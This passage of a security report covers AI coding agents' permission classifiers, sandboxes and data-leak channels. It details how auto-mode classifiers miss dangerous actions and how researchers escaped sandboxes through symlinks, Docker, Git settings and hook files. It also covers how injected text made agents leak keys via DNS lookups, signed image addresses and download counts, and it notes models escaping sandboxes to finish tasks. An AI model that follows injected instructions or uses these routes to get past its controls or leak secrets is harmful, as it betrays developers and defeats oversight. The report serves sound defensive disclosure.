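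Another group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions the group let through was 20 percentage points higher. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually approved the action when asked. Developers might behave differently, and the unwanted actions came from the agent's overreach, not from an attacker.

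### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's answer is to let a second model judge the riskier actions in the user's place. It introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic, the harness sorted each action in the March version as follows:

1. Tools that only read or search could run immediately, as could most actions that the user's own rules allowed.
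2. Edits to files inside the project could also go ahead, because the developer could review them later in version control.
3. Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier first made a quick yes-or-no decision that erred towards blocking. If it flagged the action, it ran again on the same information with step-by-step reasoning, to avoid blocking harmless work.

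The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations removed the main ingredient of "lies in the loop", because the agent couldn't use them to justify an action. Leaving out the tool results kept most injected text out of the classifier's input. If a planted instruction made the agent upload a file of passwords, the classifier received only the user's request and an unrelated upload. However, it couldn't always tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent had looked up or invented the number of a job it tried to cancel.

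A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attack therefore has to evade the filter, get the agent to follow its instructions, and produce an action that looks consistent with the user's request.

The classifier had more than 20 default rules, which covered destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (including changes to the agent's own permissions), running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing review. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back manual approval.

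The exemption for edits inside the project is the most obvious weakness, since many of the attacks on settings and build files began with such an edit. A symlink could also make an outside file look like part of the project. The exemption is safe only if the harness separately protects dangerous files and checks where each path really leads.

Codex's alternative, Auto-review, covers fewer actions. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, but according to OpenAI, it doesn't examine routine actions that the sandbox already permits. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. As with human approval, that rate doesn't measure how many approved requests were dangerous.

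### How much the classifier misses

A classifier can err by blocking a harmless action (a false positive) or by letting a dangerous one through (a miss). Anthropic has published figures for both, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently soon after its release. The figures below measure how the classifier judges an action once the agent has attempted it, whatever the cause, so they are not success rates for prompt injection.

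| Test of auto mode | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | 0.4% false positives |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 253 actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% of dangerous actions missed |
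| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into real sessions | 7% missed, down from 12% before improvements |

The 17% figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

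Ji and colleagues chose tasks that made this kind of judgement difficult, which helps explain their much higher figure. Another reason is that more than a third of the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never examined. Even among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These numbers describe an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

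The classifier compares more favourably with people. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, who had refused 13.6%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have added almost no protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It conceded in its March article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, though the evidence on approval habits suggests that few people do so for long.

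Small miss rates add up when an attacker can try repeatedly. Taking Apollo's 7%, the chance that the classifier misses at least one of ten harmful actions is:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52, or 52%

This assumes that the attempts are independent, each with a 7% chance of success. If the classifier always classifies the same action the same way, repeating an identical attempt ten times leaves the chance at 7%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 52%. Auto mode's limit on consecutive blocks restricts retries within one session, but it doesn't stop an attacker from targeting many developers. In every case the agent must first attempt the harmful action, so the chance that a planted sentence succeeds is lower than these figures.

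### Prompt injection against auto mode

The newest figures on prompt injection itself come from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or fraud.

Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks turned off and no additional safeguards, so the classifier had very little left to block. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, though it is good evidence that these models resist these attacks.

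Automated review made a clearer difference in Codex, where the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. The test used a browser connection without either company's own browser safeguards.

Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not tailor them to the models it tested. Johann Rehberger, who found the Copilot settings flaw, designed an attack specifically for Opus 5 in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the attack began with a request to summarise a web page and ran his code in 60% to 80% of attempts, depending on the variant. He ran each of three variants only five times, so the exact rates are unreliable,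 but even one success shows that a result of zero out of 720 does not rule out the risk.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger argues that the real protection has to come from isolating the agent and controlling its network access. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature in March, also recommended using it in isolated environments.

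## Sandboxes and what crossed their boundaries

A sandbox's limits apply whether or not injected text controls the agent, so they don't depend on a developer or a classifier judging each action correctly. Researchers have still found ways past the sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Google's AI code editor, Antigravity. They rarely had to defeat the operating system. In some cases the harness had set the wrong limits, and in others the agent stayed inside the sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran.

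### How local sandboxes work

On macOS, coding agents almost always use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing engine, as Lisichkin (2026) explains in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*. The harness launches a command together with a profile, a list of rules about what the command may do. A very small profile looks like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/usr"))
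```

The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the command's requests against these rules. This profile forbids everything except reading files under /usr. A usable profile needs many more exceptions, because ordinary programs hang or crash when they can't reach the system services they expect.

A profile can also start by allowing everything and then forbid particular operations. Such a profile is easier to write and rarely breaks anything, but its author has to think of every dangerous operation in advance. Lisichkin argues that only a profile that denies by default is really a sandbox. Both kinds can only remove rights the process already had.

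Linux has several mechanisms that developers can combine:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file system or the network.
- Bubblewrap is a small program that uses namespaces to start a command in an environment containing only chosen folders, some of them read-only.
- Landlock lets a process give up some of its own rights to files. The kernel then holds the process, and any program it starts, to the reduced rights.
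- Seccomp filters the requests that a process can make to the kernel.

Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer but write only to the current folder and its subfolders. Its network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only approved domains and normally prompts the user about new ones. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits.

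The user has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, and even then some commands may run outside it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, unless an administrator or user has set it to stop instead. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval. On Windows, the sandbox works only in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

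### Tools inside and outside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run directly on the developer's machine, as do MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic describes several alternatives that sandbox the whole agent.

| Where Claude Code runs | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in command sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | File tools, MCP servers and hooks |
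| Anthropic's sandbox runtime, or a container | The whole Claude Code process | The machine's kernel and other programs |
| Virtual machine | The whole process, with its own kernel | The host machine |
| Cloud session | The whole process, on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages | The developer's machine and GitHub token |

A cloud session doesn't contain most of the files an attacker would want to steal. The agent still has to download and upload code, so it receives a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's Git proxy. The proxy checks each request, for instance to make sure the agent is uploading to the permitted branch, then adds the real GitHub token outside the sandbox.

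Sandboxes also differ in who can make exceptions. With Claude Code's local sandbox, a process outside the boundary decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a persuasive injection or a tired user clicking on an approval prompt can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception.

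Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine because the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code that the agent executes still runs inside it. Another drawback of virtual machines is that a company's security monitoring software can't inspect what happens inside them.

### What vendors promised

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox on 20 October 2025. It reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, and repeated the figure in its 2026 article on containment. The figure measures how much less often the agent interrupts its user, not how many attacks the sandbox stops.

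Anthropic also overstated the protection when it claimed that sandboxing ensured that a successful prompt injection was "fully isolated", and that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to servers. A sandboxed command can read those keys unless the user has blocked the folder they are in, so preventing theft depends mainly on the network limits, and even an approved domain can be used to send the keys out. The file tools also remained outside the sandbox.

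Anthropic is more careful in its current documentation, advising against relying on the built-in sandbox alone for fully unattended runs. In one of the sandbox's two modes, sandboxed commands run without approval and can change project files even when the normal editing tools would need approval. This makes the agent less tiresome to use but removes a prompt at which the user might have caught a malicious change to a settings file.

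The other vendors made different choices:

- Codex limits a command's writes to the workspace and blocks network access unless the user turns it on.
- Cursor 2.x ran terminal commands automatically in a sandbox by default. Network access was a separate option that the user had to enable.
- Gemini CLI's macOS sandbox, which was off at launch, denies operations by default when a user turns it on.
- Antigravity's 2025 default let the model judge which commands were safe to run unasked, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Google now also offers Secure Mode, which restricts network access, blocks writes outside the workspace and is supposed to sandbox every command. In July 2026, Lisichkin described it as on by default.

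### Boundaries that the model could move

In Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, the model could influence which folder the sandbox let the agent write to. The model can specify a working folder for each command, and NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* explains that Codex could treat this folder as writable even when it lay outside the project. Injected text could therefore widen the sandbox's boundary by making the model request a folder outside the project.

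The attacker could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. The flaw did not affect the sandbox's network block. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. NVD published the record in September 2025, with a severity score of 8.6.

Five months later, Cato AI Labs reported nearly the same mistake in Cursor. Cato sells network security, and its AI team came from the company that found CurXecute. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two separate flaws. In one, CVE-2026-50548, the sandbox allowed writes to whatever working folder the model chose for a command. An attacker could steer that choice to the folder containing Cursor's own sandbox program and overwrite the program, so later commands ran without a sandbox.

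The other flaw, CVE-2026-50549, involved symlinks. Before writing a file, Cursor looked up the path's real location to check that it was inside the project. If the lookup failed, Cursor used the original path instead, which appeared to be inside the project, and wrote the file without asking. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), an attacker could force the failure by pointing the symlink at a file that didn't exist yet or by removing permission to read part of the path. A safe check would have blocked the write whenever it couldn't determine the real location. Wiz's symlink attack on Cursor, GhostApproval, has the same CVE identifier.

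Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the reports four days later because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers. That was a poor reason, since a web search result could deliver the same injected text. After Cato complained to Cursor's security team on 26 February, the team reopened them. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, although Cursor didn't confirm the symlink fix until June.

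Ravia scores each flaw 9.8, while MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) scores the working-folder flaw 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. CISA listed no known exploitation when the record appeared. The developer has to make an ordinary request that leads the agent to the attacker's text, although Ravia calls the attacks "zero-click".

Claude Code also had a symlink flaw, which required both a sandboxed command and an unsandboxed process. The sandboxed command couldn't write outside the workspace, but it could create a symlink that pointed there. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-39861* explains that when Claude Code's unsandboxed process later wrote to a path through the symlink, it changed a file outside the workspace without asking the user for permission.

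Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* credits a researcher known as philts and lists severity scores of 7.7 and 10.0 under two versions of the scoring system. After GhostApproval, Wiz recommended checking a symlink's real target before writing. This flaw shows that the check has to cover the tools outside the sandbox too.

### Seven findings from Pillar

On 20 July 2026, Pillar, which sells software that monitors agents on developers' machines, published a series of sandbox escapes and related bypasses that its researchers had found over several months. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), in almost every case the agent wrote or requested something that the sandbox allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on it, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

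| Product | What the agent did | What then acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Built an application that macOS failed to recognise as coming from a sandbox | The macOS service that opens applications | Downgraded, with no fix listed |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Asked Docker to start a container | Docker Desktop | Cursor fixed it; the other two did not treat it as a vulnerability |
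| Cursor | Replaced a project's Python program | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Put Git settings in an unprotected location | Cursor's Git integration | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Used an allowlisted command to change Git settings | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | Wrote a hook into the project | Cursor's hook system | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Wrote a task into the project | The editor's task runner | Downgraded, with no fix listed |

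Pillar's summary marks the Docker finding as fixed, but its detailed article reports a fix only for Cursor. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products, but Pillar's detailed accounts of these seven findings support that only for Cursor and OpenAI.

Cohen and colleagues group the findings into four failure modes: sandboxes that allow actions by default, project settings that act as code, command allowlists that ignore a command's options, and privileged background services.

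### A sandbox that allowed too much

Antigravity's macOS sandbox, which Lisichkin tested in build 1.15.8, allowed everything by default. It also let the agent contact Launch Services, the part of macOS that opens applications. Applications started by Launch Services run outside the agent's sandbox. As a safeguard, macOS marks files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services blocks applications with that mark.

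Lisichkin avoided the mark by building an application on a type of disk volume that can't store such marks. The application then ran with the user's full privileges. Apple had addressed a similar escape in July 2023, but the fix didn't protect a sandbox as permissive as Antigravity's, which had no rule against attaching that type of volume.

The attack worked only if the user had turned Secure Mode off, turned the terminal sandbox on and allowed commands to run without approval. Those conditions narrow the risk, but someone who had turned off approval prompts and kept the sandbox on could reasonably have expected the sandbox to contain the agent.

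A profile that denies by default would have blocked the attack without anyone having to know about this type of volume first.

### Project files that other programs run

Four of the seven findings depended on files that the agent was allowed to write inside the project. The clearest example involves Python virtual environments, which are folders containing a project's own libraries and a link to the Python program. When Cursor opens a project, its bundled Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, looks for these environments and runs the program in each to check its version.

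In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent replace the virtual environment's Python interpreter with a script. The script opened a calculator and then ran the real Python, so the extension still received the usual output. The sandbox had correctly confined the agent to the project, but the extension ran the attacker's script with full access to the machine.

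Blocking changes to folders with the usual names wouldn't have helped, because the extension recognises an environment by the files it contains. Lisichkin repeated the attack from folders called data_cache and build_output. He suggests turning off the automatic search or preventing the agent from creating the files that identify an environment. The second option would be awkward because coding agents routinely set up Python environments. Rapid7 lists the flaw as CVE-2026-73217 and gives version 3.1.2 as the fix.

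Cursor's Git protection failed for a similar reason. It covered the usual location of a repository's settings, but Git can keep them elsewhere. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) describes how a sandboxed agent could create a repository that Cursor treated as normal. Cursor's own Git integration then ran a program named in the repository's core.fsmonitor setting. GitSpawn used the same setting but needed a repository that arrived with malicious settings, whereas here the agent created them.

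Exploiting the hook flaw, CVE-2026-48124, required only a project settings file that the agent could write. Cursor loaded hooks from this file and ran them outside the sandbox. Pillar Security gives the flaw a score of 8.5 and argues that files should be judged by whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust and execute them.

In Antigravity, the agent could add a task that ran automatically when the project opened. The editor's writing tools blocked changes to several sensitive files, but not to the task file. In *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026), the last part of the injected text made the agent ask the user to restart Antigravity. After the restart, the task ran outside Secure Mode with the user's privileges.

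Google classed both Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but downgraded them because it considered them hard to exploit. For the first, it said an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing injected text. That is a fair objection to the macOS attack, which also required Secure Mode to be off. It is less convincing for the task file attack, which worked with Secure Mode on, because people restart their editors regularly.

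### The Codex command that skipped the sandbox

Codex treated a built-in list of commands as safe and ran them without approval and outside the sandbox. One was `git show`, which normally displays information about a commit (a saved change to a project) but also has an option that writes its output to a file.

In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used this option to change a project's Git settings so that Git started a program chosen by the attacker the next time someone asked it to compare versions of the code. In the demonstration, the user asked Codex for help with a changelog and pointed it to outside documentation that contained the injected text. Codex asked for approval before trying to download something with another command, but it ran `git show` without asking.

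This differs from the rest of Pillar's series because the command never ran inside the sandbox. Vaughan (2026) wrote in June that Codex's "sandbox-first architecture" avoids the class of flaw found in Cursor's allowlist, but Codex's built-in safe list had been an exception to that architecture until a few months earlier.

Fogel reported the flaw through the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd on 7 January 2026. Bugcrowd's reviewers couldn't reproduce it at first, because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel argued that the refusal didn't matter, since a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth, and nothing else in Codex would have stopped the command. OpenAI accepted the report, scored it 8.6 and released a fix in version 0.95.0 on 4 February.

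*WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, lists several related options, including ones that start outside programs. Codex now checks a Git command's options and settings and requires approval for anything that isn't read-only. The flaw had no CVE identifier when Mend.io updated the entry in July.

### Docker as a way around the sandbox

Many developers use Docker to run software in containers. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs a privileged service in the background, and other programs send it requests through a socket, a local connection point that appears in the file system. The service has access to files that a sandboxed agent can't change.

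The macOS sandboxes in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all denied operations by default. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) found that an agent in any of the three could use Docker to start a highly privileged container if network access was turned on. From inside it, the agent could read and change the user's whole home folder through Docker's file-sharing system. The sandbox didn't block those changes because Docker made them.

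The vendors gave three different answers to much the same report:

- Cursor treated it as a high-severity flaw and fixed it.
- OpenAI agreed that this wasn't intended behaviour and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to issue a CVE identifier.
- The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explained the risk.

OpenAI's reason was that Codex blocks access to any socket the user hasn't explicitly allowed. Lisichkin's test, however, needed only general network access, so OpenAI may have been describing a newer set of permissions. OpenAI is right that the attack doesn't work against Codex's default settings, but developers have to turn on network access for routine jobs such as installing packages, and few would expect that to give an agent control over files outside the project.

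Pillar's series doesn't cover Claude Code, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that allowing a command to access Docker's socket effectively gives it access to the host machine. Anthropic also says that the component that blocks such sockets on Linux is optional. Without it, a command may still be able to access Docker even if the file sandbox works as described.

### A search tool outside Secure Mode

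Pillar had already found another way past Antigravity's Secure Mode. Lisichkin (2026) examined the agent's built-in file search tool, find_by_name, in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*. The tool passed the agent's search text unchecked to a command-line program. If the text began with a hyphen, the program treated it as an option, and one option made it run another program on every file it found.

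Injected text could therefore make the agent create a script and then run it by "searching" for it. Secure Mode didn't prevent this because it restricted shell commands, and Antigravity treated the search as a call to one of its own tools. Lisichkin confirmed the attack with Secure Mode on and automatic command execution off, the strictest configuration available.

Google received the report on 7 January 2026 and marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February. Two small changes, checking the search text and marking the end of the program's options, would have prevented it. But running the search program inside the sandbox would also have limited the damage from undiscovered mistakes.

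### How far stronger isolation would help

Lisichkin argues that an agent shouldn't share the developer's kernel. He recommends containers, human approval or systems such as gVisor, which handles a program's kernel requests to limit its direct contact with the kernel. Pillar's findings only partly support this argument, because none of them depended on breaking the kernel. A separate virtual machine would have kept the agent away from the Mac's Docker service and Launch Services. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the Python attack, because a developer might open the same project folder in an editor on the host, where the editor's extension would run the altered program.

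Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that an agent in any sandbox that allows writes to the project can still modify the code. The sandbox runtime blocks writes to several dangerous files, including Git hooks, MCP configuration and shell start-up files. It checks each write as it happens on macOS, but on Linux it builds the list of protected files when the session starts, so it can miss a repository that the agent creates later.

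Anthropic also warns that an agent able to write Claude Code's own settings could add a hook that runs unsandboxed the next time the user starts Claude Code. It leaves part of the protection to users, telling them to block writes to those settings and to review writable files after an unattended run. Pillar found the same weakness in Cursor.

A sandbox needs a firm boundary even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. In its experience, established components such as seccomp, gVisor and hypervisors have held up, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed.

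No one appears to have published an escape from the virtual machine behind Claude Code's cloud sessions. When network access was off, none of the Codex flaws described above let a command that stayed inside the sandbox reach the network. The table lists each product's published sandbox findings and what its limits still prevent when they work as described.

| Product | Stated protection | Published finding | Status | What the sandbox still prevents |
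|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the developer's machine | A successful injection is "fully isolated" (October 2025) | Writing through a symlink | Fixed in 2.1.64 | Sandboxed commands writing directly outside allowed folders or connecting to unapproved domains |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Git credentials stay outside the sandbox (October 2025) | No public escape found | Not applicable | Direct access to the developer's machine or GitHub token |
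| Codex | Writes stay in the workspace; network access is off by default | Folder chosen by the model; `git show`; Docker with network access on | First two fixed in 0.39.0 and 0.95.0; Docker classed as informational | Sandboxed commands writing directly outside the workspace or, by default, using the network |
| Cursor | Commands run in a sandbox by default (version 2.x) | DuneSlide; Python, Git and hook findings; Docker with network access on | All fixed | Sandboxed commands writing directly outside the workspace |
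| Gemini CLI | An optional sandbox limits writes to the workspace and temporary folders | Docker with network access on | Google considers the risk documented | Sandboxed commands writing directly to other folders |
| Antigravity | Secure Mode sandboxes commands and blocks outside writes | File search; task file; macOS escape with Secure Mode off | File search fixed in February 2026; no fix listed for the others | Shell commands and file-writing tools making direct changes outside the workspace in Secure Mode |

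## How secrets leave the developer's machine

Local sandboxes usually restrict what an agent can write more tightly than what it can read, so whether a hijacked agent can steal a login key depends largely on whether it can send data off the machine.

A leak, or exfiltration, normally requires three things:

- access to a secret, such as a key in a project file or some private source code
- injected instructions that tell the agent to collect the secret and send it
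- an outgoing channel, meaning some way for the data to reach the attacker

In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that a chat tool can leak private data if it handles that data alongside untrusted text and displays images from the web. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the leak. The first two are hard to remove from a coding agent, because it has to read the project to do its job and nobody has found a reliable way to stop models from following planted text. Many fixes therefore close a channel through which data could leave, such as the display of web images.

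An agent can leak a secret through any request whose address or contents it controls, if the attacker can observe some trace of that request. In an automated build, the agent may only have to write the secret in a pull request comment or a public job log.

Sometimes a malicious setting takes the place of injected instructions, as in the API key theft that Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated against Claude Code.

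### Name lookups

Before a program can contact a website, the computer has to look up the site's numerical address in DNS. The lookup can leak data even if the program never connects to the site:

1. A program asks for the address of a name such as `stolen-data.example.com`. The attacker owns example.com, and the first part of the name is the secret.
2. The computer passes the question to a DNS resolver, a server that an employer or internet provider usually operates.
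3. The resolver has no stored answer for this name, so it asks the server responsible for example.com.
4. The attacker runs that server and reads the secret in the name.

A firewall that blocks connections to unknown servers may still let the lookup through, because the computer contacts only its usual resolver.

Johann Rehberger used this channel against Claude Code in 2025. In his Embrace The Red post *Claude Code*, he explains that the agent ran a built-in list of supposedly safe commands without asking the user. Rehberger gave Claude the list and asked it to find a way to abuse one of them. Claude picked four network tools that all look up domain names, including ping, which tests whether another computer responds.

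Rehberger then planted instructions in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it took an API key from the project's .env file, where developers often keep credentials, and put the key in a hostname for ping to look up. It did this without showing an approval prompt.

Claude refused Rehberger's first, more direct attempts, so he disguised the step that read the key. Claude also refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use, but accepted an ordinary domain that he controlled. These refusals fit Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models resist injections largely by recognising familiar attacks.

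Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four tools from the allowlist. Anthropic gave the flaw a severity score of 7.1 and told him on 6 June that it had fixed the problem. The fix is in version 1.0.4. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to an overly broad allowlist.

Amazon Q Developer had the same weakness. According to Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *Amazon Q Developer*, the product sorted commands into categories such as "readonly", "mutate" and "destructive", and ran read-only commands without asking. It classed ping as read-only, although ping can send data out without changing anything on the developer's machine.

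Amazon released a fix on 29 July 2025 in version 1.24.0 of Amazon Q Developer's language server, which asks for confirmation before running commands such as ping. AWS published a bulletin describing the fix, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), ten weeks later in response to Rehberger's blog posts.

The bulletin understates the flaw. It describes the leaked data as "metadata", although a lookup can carry any short piece of text, including a password. It also says a developer had to accept an injected suggestion, but the commands ran without confirmation, so it isn't clear what the developer would have accepted.

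Requiring approval for a few tools closes only part of this channel. Almost any program that uses the network looks up domain names, so a sandbox has to control those lookups too. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes a test of the isolated environment where Claude runs code for chat users. The sandbox's proxy blocked web requests, but name lookups happened before the proxy applied its restrictions, so they could still leak data. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, extended the leak into a two-way connection that also let an attacker send commands.

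### Images in the chat window

Many chat windows display images that the model includes in its answers. The model writes the image's address, and the browser or editor fetches the image automatically. If the address contains a secret, the server receives it, and the user may notice nothing. Diagrams that can include remote images create the same risk.

GitHub had already dealt with one such flaw in Copilot Chat for VS Code. According to Willison, GitHub stopped the chat from loading images from untrusted domains. Pages on GitHub's website could similarly load images only from GitHub's own domains.

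GitHub loads outside images, such as those in a README, through a proxy called Camo. GitHub replaces each image's address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature, and Camo fetches an image only if the signature is valid. An injected model can't produce valid signatures, so it can't make up a new Camo address that contains a secret.

A researcher at Legit Security, which sells software security products, found a way around this in June 2025. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes the attack:

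1. The attacker gets GitHub to generate a signed Camo address for every letter and symbol. Each one leads to an invisible image on the attacker's server.
2. The attacker opens a pull request and hides the list of addresses, along with instructions, in a comment in its description. GitHub has an official feature for comments that don't appear on the page.
3. Someone with access to private repositories asks Copilot Chat to explain the pull request. Copilot works with that person's permissions, so it can read the same private repositories.
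4. Copilot finds the secret and spells it out as a row of images, one per character.
5. The browser loads the images through Camo, and the attacker reads the secret from the order in which the requests arrive.

The model only had to arrange addresses that GitHub had already signed, not create new ones. In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. The researcher also got it to search a victim's code for Amazon cloud keys and send out what it found.

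Legit Security gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6. GitHub reported fixing it on 14 August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. The fix is blunt, but users lose little because most answers about code don't need images.

The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes press coverage from 8 October, when the CamoLeak attack became public. It classifies the attack as an incident that had already caused harm by leaking private code. That overstates the evidence, because Legit Security describes only its own tests.

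### Remote JSON schemas

The editor can also leak data through a file that the agent writes. JSON is a common format for data and settings, and a JSON file can contain the web address of its schema. Many editors automatically download the schema to check the file and suggest entries.

Before version 0.51.0, Cursor by default downloaded the schemas that JSON files linked to. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025), an agent under an attacker's control could write a JSON file that made Cursor contact any address without the user's confirmation. The agent only had to include the stolen data in the schema's address. It didn't need permission to run commands or use the network, because Cursor made the request itself.

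Cursor fixed the vulnerability by turning off schema downloads by default. Without schemas, the editor no longer offered suggestions or checks for some of the most common files in JavaScript projects, which a user complained about in *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum. VS Code has a setting that allows schema downloads only from trusted domains, but Cursor hadn't adopted it. A Cursor employee could offer only a switch that allows downloads from all domains, and suggested turning it on just for trusted projects.

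The user replied that this wouldn't limit what an agent could steal, since an agent working in a trusted project may be able to read files anywhere on the machine. The employee agreed and called a list of trusted domains the proper solution, but couldn't say when Cursor would add one. An agent that can edit the project's settings file without approval could also undo the workaround by turning downloads back on, because the switch is in that file.

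### Approved sites that pass data on

A list of trusted domains works only if nobody can use those domains to pass data to an attacker. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had a built-in exception for Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and datasets. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that the tool could fetch any page there without asking the user for permission, including files an attacker had uploaded. The exception applied even when the user had restricted which tools Claude Code could use.

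Downloading files from Hugging Face can leak a secret because Hugging Face counts downloads, even though a download doesn't seem to send the publisher anything. An attacker could publish a set of files there and use injected text to make the agent download some of them, with the secret determining which ones. The attacker could then work out the secret from the counts. When the agent was Claude Code, it communicated only with Hugging Face, which did nothing unusual.

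The flaw, CVE-2026-54316, affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. It has a medium severity score of 6.0. When the record appeared on 23 June 2026, CISA listed no known exploitation.

An approved server can also contact the attacker directly. AIR, the firm behind Plugin4Shell, demonstrated this in October 2026 with Vercel Sandbox, which many developers use to run code in isolation. Vercel Sandbox can limit connections to a list of approved destinations. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), AIR got around the list with a specially made digital certificate, a file that a computer presents to prove its identity.

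The agent sent the certificate to an approved server. While checking it, that server sent a request containing the data to AIR's server. Certificates can include web addresses where the recipient should look for more information, so AIR probably put the data in one of those. The sandbox never connected to AIR's server, so its filter had no forbidden connection to block.

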